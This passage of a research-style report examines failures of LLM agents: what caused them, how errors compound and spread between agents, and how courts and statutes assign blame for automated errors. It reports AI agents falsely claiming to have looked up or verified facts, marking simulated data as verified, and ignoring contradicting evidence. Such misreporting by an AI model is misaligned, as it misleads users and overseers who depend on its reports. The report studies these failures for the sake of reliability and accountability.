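*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, uses that run as its example and studies 95 other failed runs in detail, all by teams of agents. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a collection that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, in which agents try to answer test questions. For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

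| How the error began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool's interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective instructions | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

Some agents falsely claimed to have looked something up or checked it. Some agents also gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool reported success.

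If human input means only the question, at most four of the 95 errors were human mistakes that the agents carried out. Some of those four may have started with the agents, because in ten runs a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the question or a different question. These runs don't show how often agents amplify human error in ordinary work, because people write test questions carefully so that each has a clear answer, which leaves little human error to amplify. Human mistakes would make up a larger share of the errors in an office where clerks mistype loan thresholds.

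In the 88 Who&When runs, errors entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67 percent of the run later. In a 30-step run, that would mean an error at about step five and a visible failure about 20 steps later. In 37 of the runs, the error began before the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step only acted on it.

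These runs come from a collection released in 2025, so the agents used older models than those available at the end of 2026. Newer models also make many of their errors in understanding the task. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 31 problems from paid consulting projects in operations research, the mathematics of planning things like schedules and deliveries. The models had to work out from a client's documents what to optimize, and could question a simulated client at any time.

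Only two of the eleven models erred most often in writing and delivering the program. The others more often got the problem itself wrong, for example by misstating a constraint or the client's goal, so a program could run perfectly and still solve the wrong problem. The models asked between 87 and 98 percent of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. Depending on the model, between 11 and 37 percent of those early questions led to a confirmed fix. Later questions were rare but sometimes more useful. For one model, 71 percent of the questions asked while checking a complete draft led to a confirmed fix.

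### Evidence that the agents did not use

An early error does less harm if the agent notices it later. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

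In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a checking program flagged that something was wrong. The agent usually responded by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, typically because the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief. Agents stuck in a loop then went back to a slightly different version of it.

These figures partly reflect how the runs were selected. If a team uses the evidence to correct its mistake, the run will often succeed, so a study of failures will not include it. Even in the failed runs, agents corrected some mistakes. In 11 of the 88 runs, the human reviewers had marked an earlier step than Wang and colleagues did, and in most of those the agents had corrected the marked mistake and then failed because of another. To find out how often agents ignore contradicting evidence, researchers would also need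 to examine successful runs of the same tasks.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each run, the study also judged which controls could have observed the error and acted on the affected part of the system. A run could have several such controls, but only one counted as the most direct.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
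| Goal, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Automatic limits on permitted actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Enforced rules for handoffs between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
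| Keeping untrusted data apart from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

An independent judge could have caught the most errors, but it was rarely the most direct remedy. Recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, mainly those with invented facts, because a rule against storing claims without a source would have kept those facts out.

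The last row seems to conflict with another finding from the study, that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. The likely explanation is that a saved copy helps only if something else detects the error first. In another 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed it again.

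Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the table records judgments about what might have worked. A control in a position to catch an error may still miss it. In 44 of the 95 runs, a checking step had already approved something wrong. A judge built on the same model as the agents could also miss the same errors they do.

The annotator was a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which read each log in full and followed a written protocol. Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it, and they expect a human check to change some of the labels for how errors began. Each entry cites a step in the log so that others can verify it.

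The runs also involved no people after the task began, so they can't show how often a supervisor would have caught an error or added one. Because the agents worked in test environments, none of them changed a system that others relied on, unlike the agent at PocketOS.

### Failures that developers report

Agents in everyday use depend on outside services that change or break. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collects failures from research papers and from GitHub, where developers share code and report problems. It classifies a failure as agentic if the agent's own avoidable behavior was mainly responsible, non-agentic if outside conditions were, and mixed if both contributed or the evidence was inconclusive.

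| Class | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 618 (51.7%) | 271 (68.3%) |
| Non-agentic | 568 (47.5%) | 100 (25.2%) |
| Mixed | 10 (0.8%) | 26 (6.5%) |
| Total | 1,196 | 397 |

The same symptom can belong to any of the three classes. A call to an outside service may fail because the agent invented a setting, the service was down, or the service returned a malformed reply that the agent didn't check. Of the 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out actions, 61 percent were non-agentic.

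Li and colleagues warn against comparing the GitHub and research paper columns directly, because a language model assigned some of the labels for the papers. But the two sources also differ in the more detailed categories. Failures of outside tools and services made up 26.3 percent of the GitHub cases and 2.8 percent of those from papers. Planning failures made up 0.7 percent of the GitHub cases and 8.1 percent of those from papers.

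The study doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that a broken service produces an error message, which a developer can paste into a report, while a poor plan may only produce a mediocre answer that nobody reports. Researchers often choose to study reasoning, and they test agents in environments where the tools work. Tools and outside systems caused only 8 percent of the errors in the 95 failed runs, which fits this explanation. Agents in everyday use may also encounter more broken services, and the data can't distinguish this from differences in reporting.

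The GitHub figures are a poor measure of how often joint errors occur, because a language model split each report into episodes with a single fault before anyone assigned the classes. If a joint error needed both a bad setting and a missing check, the split could turn it into two failures, one non-agentic and one agentic. The 0.8 percent in the mixed class is therefore probably far below the true share of joint errors.

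"Non-agentic" errors include service outages and badly formatted input, which may have come from a person or another program, so the label doesn't mean human error.

### How errors compound over a long task

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make an error. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then:

chance that every step succeeds = *p*ⁿ

With a 99 percent success rate per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of an error-free run falls below 50 percent at 69 steps. To complete 100 steps without an error 90 percent of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per step.

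Steps in real runs are not independent, partly because models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and knowledge a task required, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier steps. The models' later accuracy fell. Because the researchers chose where to put the wrong answers, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop.

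Records of ordinary runs show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. When the coding agent SWE-agent ran on GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Difficult code may explain some of that gap by causing both the first failure and the next.

Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and succeeds at 98 percent of steps on the other half. It still averages 99 percent per step, but it completes 100 steps without an error in 57 percent of tasks because its errors are concentrated in the harder half.

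One error does not have to ruin a run, either. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is sound, contaminated by an error or permanently failed. At each step, a sound run has a 3 percent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 11 percent of runs get through 100 steps without failing permanently. That share rises to 31 percent if a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of being repaired at each step, and to 64 percent if the chance is 25 percent.

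If an agent made new errors half as often and repaired none of them, about 31 percent of runs would also last 100 steps. At these invented rates, a modest ability to find and fix errors helps as much as halving the rate of new ones. An agent that makes a new plan but keeps the old false belief gets little of the benefit of repair.

### How errors spread between agents

When agents work in teams, one agent's error can become another's input. The most widely quoted numbers on this come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These trace-level factors are estimated from the text that agents produce during a run. They measure extra computation, not wrong final answers, as the paper's success rates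 show.

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents whose outputs a program combines | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator and direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

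A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so a team could fail at most 1.9 times as many. The values in the last column, calculated from the average success rates, are close to the range of 1.1 to 1.3 that the paper gives for its task-level factor. The independent agents did worst, which is unsurprising because the program that combined their outputs didn't compare or check them.

The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict performance in the paper's own regression, which covered 260 combinations of model, task set and team arrangement. The *p*-value was 0.658, so an association at least this strong would appear about two times in three if there were no real association. The factor appeared to matter more on tasks where a single agent already did well (*p* = 0.022), but that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of predictors tested.

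The regression was a weak test in any case. The paper assigned each arrangement a single factor for all six sets of tasks, so the factor takes only five different values. With so few values, the regression can hardly separate the factor's effect from the effects of other differences between the arrangements.

Planting a known error and following it measures spread more directly. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, did this with six frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. They counted how many agents repeated or relied on the notice, leaving out any that explicitly rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, and giving some agents the role of reviewer did not reliably stop it.

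In two frameworks where a supervisor passes messages to workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached all the agents. An error that began with a worker reached 15.9 percent of them in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other.

Hearing the same claim from several colleagues also makes an agent more likely to adopt it. If *k* colleagues hold the false claim and each has a chance *β* of passing it on in a round, then:

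chance of adopting the claim = 1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ

For teams in which all the agents talk to one another, a *β* of 0.37 best fitted the experiments. At that value, one colleague would persuade an agent 37 percent of the time, and three would do so 75 percent of the time. Three colleagues who all got the claim from the same notice make it more likely to spread, even though they add no new evidence for it.

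This experiment comes closer to studying amplified human error than most research on agents. A manager might make the mistake of leaving an outdated notice in the instructions, and a new employee would probably believe it too. But the experiment measured only how many agents adopted the error, without measuring the harm that followed. It also placed the error in the instructions, which agents have the most reason to trust.

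Close contact between agents can also protect a team. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53 percent of their tasks, compared with about 3 percent for chains and hierarchies, because the correct information could reach an agent by another route. There is no such route when every agent receives the same false claim from the start.

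### When the mistake comes from the user

The most useful experiment for distinguishing errors that agents amplify from errors they create would give agents a user's mistaken instruction and count how often they questioned it. The available studies come close, but none does exactly this.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined agents that help simulated customers, for example with phone service or deliveries. A search program kept changing the customers' manner to find behavior that made the agents fail. Some customers gave very little information, and others added their requests one at a time. Average scores fell in all 28 combinations of seven agents and four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. Because the program searched for difficult customers, these results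 don't show how agents do with typical ones.

Agents repeatedly failed because they trusted what a customer reported without verifying it. This happened often when customers gave little information or left an agent's wrong assumption uncorrected. The simulated customers had to keep to the true facts of the task, and a human audit found that they had done so in 148 of 150 failures. The results therefore show that agents check too little, but they don't show what agents do when a customer is wrong.

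Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kraishan, which suggests that agents would often miss a plausible mistake. Kraishan made tools return faulty results, and the agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials but a wrong value that looked reasonable in only 59 percent. A mistyped income threshold of 3,500 also looks reasonable. However, agents may be less willing to challenge a figure from their user than one that a tool returns.

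Researchers could run the manual-execution test directly as an experiment. They would give agents and people the same instructions, some correct and some containing a typical slip, and compare how often each group questioned the slip.

### How well software finds the responsible step

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the Who&When collection of runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time. Random guessing would identify the step about 10 percent of the time in a typical short run from that collection and about 3 percent of the time in a typical long one.

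Later tests gave similar results. Wang and colleagues report that in LongRCA, a collection of long runs, the cause of failure lay a median of 48 steps before the end, and the best method found the exact step 13.2 percent of the time. In TRAVERSE, which has 2,518 human-labeled runs, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs.

The model annotator in the study of 95 failed runs seems to have done better. Without using the human labels, it chose the marked step in 45 percent of the 88 Who&When runs and came within one step in 59 percent. This suggests that a newer model with a detailed protocol can improve on the methods of 2025, but the comparison is loose. The annotator was told to find where the error began, which may not be the step whose correction would have saved the run. The human labels had also been public for over a year, so the model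 may have seen them in training.

Some of the labels are doubtful. Wang and colleagues searched all 184 Who&When runs for a particular kind of crash, using a text scan that required no judgment from a model. In 26 of the 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended its work. In 25 of these, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed the coordinator for four of those 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. An automated method that correctly identified the crash would have lost points when scored against these labels.

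## Who is blamed: courts, statutes and two public scandals

Researchers who blame the wrong agent for a failed run put a bad label in a dataset, but the same mistake did far more damage in two government scandals. The British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls that its own software could create. In Australia, officials chose a faulty rule for calculating welfare debts, and a computer applied it to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to prove it wrong.

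### Horizon and the missing money

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office equipped their branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Staff entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters.

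A fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how Horizon could create a shortfall. The screen froze while a worker was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash. The worker pressed Enter repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to have received £32,000 and to be missing £24,000. A clerk keeping a paper ledger would have entered the cash once. The Post Office could have called it user error, as Amazon did with its Cost Explorer outage, but most people would have pressed Enter again when the screen froze. If that counts as normal use, the error originated in the software.

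In December 2019 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, that bugs in the Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls and had caused them. By then courts had been convicting subpostmasters for two decades. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, writes that reportedly more than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty, which suggests either that subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or that the new system was faulty.

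Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, without requiring each person to appeal. Identifying those people has taken longer. By 23 October 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the law had quashed, according to a summary of the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026).

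The Post Office defended Horizon as generally reliable. Even if that had been true, it would have been weak evidence against any one person. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month. Theft causes a shortfall in one account in 5,000, and the software creates a false one in one account in 10,000. If these are the only causes, then:

chance that a shortfall is false = software's rate ÷ (software's rate + theft rate) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.0003 = 1/3

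The software is right 99.99 percent of the time, but a third of the people it flags are innocent. A court needs to know how often the software fails compared with how often people steal, and the Post Office's general assurance included neither figure.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made such assurances easier to rely on. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti recounted the history in the House of Lords in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice. The courts then fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary" (Ministry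 of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

A defendant can rebut the presumption, but whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence needed to do so. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, repeatedly asked for records that might have revealed faults in Horizon. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

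It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its writer's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. DIGIT reported that the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

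Neither point shows that the presumption was blameless. A rule about the burden of proof can affect a case even if nobody mentions it, because prosecutors leave out proof they do not need. But the government is right that the old section 69 might not have saved Misra. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon at her trial, and his evidence might have satisfied the section, so she needed the fault records more than a different burden of proof.

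Another statute still in force, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, treats human input as the likely source of error. When a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, a criminal court can admit it only if someone proves that the information was accurate. The section also preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. The proof requirement is a reasonable guard against amplified errors, because it makes the prosecution check what people typed, but it doesn't guard against errors the system creates, such as turning one correct delivery of £8,000 into four.

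Campaigners tried to change this in 2026. Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back section 69, then in March offered a narrower amendment that would have removed the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Peers from several parties supported it (debate transcript, Westminster Brief). Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime ally of the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister explained that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests. He pointed out that courts there had not "ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament).

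Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead, and the bill became law without it on 29 April. Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe the changes as promoting compliance with existing law, including section 129, and warn of "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer had worked. That concern is real, since almost every prosecution now includes phone records, camera footage or a breath test. It applied less to Chakrabarti's second amendment, which would have required proof mainly where someone had a reasonable challenge.

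The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made the next set of amendments on 29 June but did not change the rules on hearsay, where the draft changes belong. Neither the new act nor those amendments removed the presumption.

Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could dispute a computer's output without access to the system that produced it. The question also applies to current cases. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that ran on floppy disks and also had faults. Lord Beamish told the House that the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament). He estimated that the Post Office had already spent over £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

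### Robodebt and the averaged income

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010, ran from 2015 to November 2019. According to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided a person's income evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the person appeared to have been overpaid.

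Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over each of the year's 26 fortnights. The claimant truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the scheme treats them as having earned $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

A simplified benefit, with invented rates, shows the size of the debt. It pays $550 a fortnight, lets people earn $150 without penalty and then takes away 60 cents for every further dollar:

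benefit = $550 − 0.6 × (income − $150), with no reduction below $150 and no payment below zero

At an income of $1,000 the benefit is $40, so the scheme calculates that the claimant received $510 too much each fortnight. Whether averaging does any harm depends on the pattern of earnings.

| Earnings and claim | Correct benefit for the year | Benefit after averaging | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 for half the year, claims only in the other half | $7,150 | $520 | False debt of $6,630 |
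| $1,000 in every fortnight, claims all year | $1,040 | $1,040 | None |
| $300 for half the year, nothing in the other half, claims all year | $13,130 | $14,300 | Hides up to $1,170 of any real overpayment |

Averaging is accurate when income is steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* summarizes a report that the welfare researcher Peter Whiteford wrote for the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the scheme. He found that hardly any recipients with earnings had stable incomes. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The method could also conceal genuine overpayments, as the last row of the table shows.

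This was an amplified error, because a clerk told to average incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts, and a different rule would have prevented them. Clerks had used averaging before, but compliance officers also examined the file, talked to the recipient and asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, the department could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed, and recipients who didn't supply details to contradict it faced a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty. Self-Employed Australia has reproduced the passages of the inquiry's report that describe these changes. For the claimant in the example, the penalty would have brought the debt to $7,293.

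According to press accounts at the time, the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week, a factor of 52 from volume alone. Removing the officers' checks must also have raised the share of wrong debts, so the full amplification factor would be higher.

Horizon began with faulty software and Robodebt with a faulty instruction. In both cases, an institution treated a computer's figure as the truth, and the people it accused had to find old records to disprove it.

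The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the prime minister's statement; Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). According to the Royal Commission's official record, averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would not comply with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), but the government continued the scheme for another three years.

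Holmes blamed ministers and senior officials, not the software. She found, for example, that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

Holding individuals to account proved difficult. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate them but reversed that decision in 2025 after an independent review. The commission published its report on the six, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026, almost eleven years after the scheme began. Taxpayers paid for the redress. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

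### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Horizon and Robodebt were disputes about whether a person had done wrong. Bad bargains made by software raise a different problem in contract law. A court may cancel a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew it, but a program has no knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how to apply this rule when two programs made the contract.

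Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it to keep the market supplied with offers. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but did not update the program that placed its offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers, so very few offers to trade ether for bitcoin were left.

B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that set its prices from that list. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set the program to sell ether at about 10 bitcoins each when the list was too short. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly treated two customers who had traded with borrowed money as no longer having enough security for their loans. It closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

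B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. At the usual price it would have received around 12 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 then sued Quoine.

By this report's tests, the error was joint. Updating Quoine's program after the password change would have prevented it. So would having a human dealer close the positions, because no dealer would have paid 250 times the market price. Quoine argued that B2C2 should not be able to hold the two customers to the bargain because they had bought by mistake, and the court had to decide only whether that was right.

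Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract. They reasoned that its program was deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They found that Boonen had not known, when he wrote the program or at any time up to the trades, that someone would accept a price of 10 bitcoins only by mistake, and that he had not set the price to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen it largely to protect B2C2 when data ran short. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

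Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it made little sense to look only at what a programmer had in mind beforehand when the program was meant to trade without anyone watching. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades.

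His question is close to the manual-execution test, since it puts a competent person in the machine's place. The majority's approach makes contracts more certain, which matters to a firm that has already resold what it bought. But the programmer of a learning system may have no idea what price it will quote, so a court that looks for guilty knowledge at the time the program was written will almost never find it, and the owner will keep the windfall. The trial judge had expressly limited his reasoning to deterministic programs and left the harder case of programs that learn for later.

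### Air Canada's chatbot

Two years after that ruling, a much smaller dispute began when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travelers, and its chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow such refunds after travel.

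Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission".

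In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

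Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have amplified a human mistake, such as an employee typing the wrong policy into a script, or it may have created the error itself by garbling a correct policy. Rivers did not have to find out which, because the airline owed its customers reasonable care in either case. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it shows how a court can settle a claim by a member of the public without tracing the error.

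### Statutes in California and the European Union

California has written part of this reasoning into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the act, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. Foreseeability may prove the most important of these defenses for errors that originate with the AI. A company that can't argue that the AI acted on its own may still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the AI to do what it did, and the two arguments will often rest on the same facts. The act also creates no new right to sue, so the injured person still has to prove negligence or another existing claim.

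The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further for a narrower set of harms. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defect even if they were not careless. It will cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, people suing a company there will generally have to rely on the older national rules until the country's parliament acts.

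| | California's AB 316 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Anyone with an existing legal claim | Individuals, not companies |
| Who may have to pay | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | Mainly manufacturers and importers |
| What the claimant must prove | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Defect, damage and a link between them |
| Argument ruled out | The AI acted autonomously | The manufacturer took reasonable care |
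| Some defenses left | Causation, foreseeability, other people's fault | The defect arose later and outside the manufacturer's control, or science could not have revealed it |

The directive also addresses the difficulty the subpostmasters had in proving that a system was faulty. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This nearly reverses the English presumption, but only in civil claims for compensation, not in criminal trials.

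The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Most of the losses described so far fall outside it. Mizuho and PocketOS are companies. A borrower refused by a faulty program, or a passenger who overpays for a ticket, has lost only money. The borrower and the passenger would have to sue under contract, negligence or discrimination law.

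A successful claim usually leads to a second dispute over who bears the cost in the end. Under the directive, companies liable for the same damage each owe the victim the full amount, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the others. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own carelessness can. The court in the Mizuho case similarly took off 30 percent for the broker's conduct. In California, too, a defendant who pays can generally seek a share from others at fault.

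When businesses dispute a loss, their contract often determines who bears it. Mizuho had accepted exchange rules that excluded liability for ordinary negligence, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability. A small lender that compensates customers for a supplier's faulty program may therefore recover little of that money from the supplier. The distinction between errors a system amplifies and errors it creates matters most in this dispute between lender and supplier, where the lender says the program was faulty and the supplier says the lender misused it.

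### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The statutes are based on the assumption that a person or company can always be held responsible for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, doubted this for machines that learn. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could have known about it and had some control over it. The maker of an ordinary program meets these conditions by setting its rules, but the maker of a learning system doesn't, because the system changes its rules after release. The operator can't predict those rules either. Matthias concluded that society has to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed.

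The best reply is that a lender can control how it uses a learning program even if it can't control each output. The lender knows that the program will make some errors nobody can foresee, much as a dog's owner knows that the dog may bite. It can test the program, limit what it decides and switch it off. A lender that neglects these precautions can fairly be blamed, even if no one could have predicted the particular error. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues along related lines that existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases.

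This reply leaves a small gap, because a lender might take every reasonable precaution and still do harm. The law can make the lender pay without blaming it, as the European directive does with manufacturers. That will satisfy a victim who wants compensation, but it may not satisfy one who wants somebody to admit wrongdoing.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) described how blame can fall on the wrong person when an automated system fails. She compared people who work with these systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though that person may have had very little control. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand in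 conditions where they had had little practice doing so.

Horizon is an extreme case. The subpostmasters could not control the software or see how it worked, yet some went to prison for its errors while the Post Office continued to call it reliable.

The nearest human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They also found serious failings at Uber. Calling her a crumple zone shouldn't excuse her for neglecting a job she had agreed to do, although Bainbridge's point that people can't watch an uneventful display for long makes her lapse easier to understand. When assigning blame, it helps to ask what the person could have seen and done in the time available. The Citigroup trader had a window showing $196 billion, whereas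 a subpostmaster had only a figure that did not match the till.

The financial regulators avoided crumple zones in the Citigroup and Knight cases by penalizing the firms.

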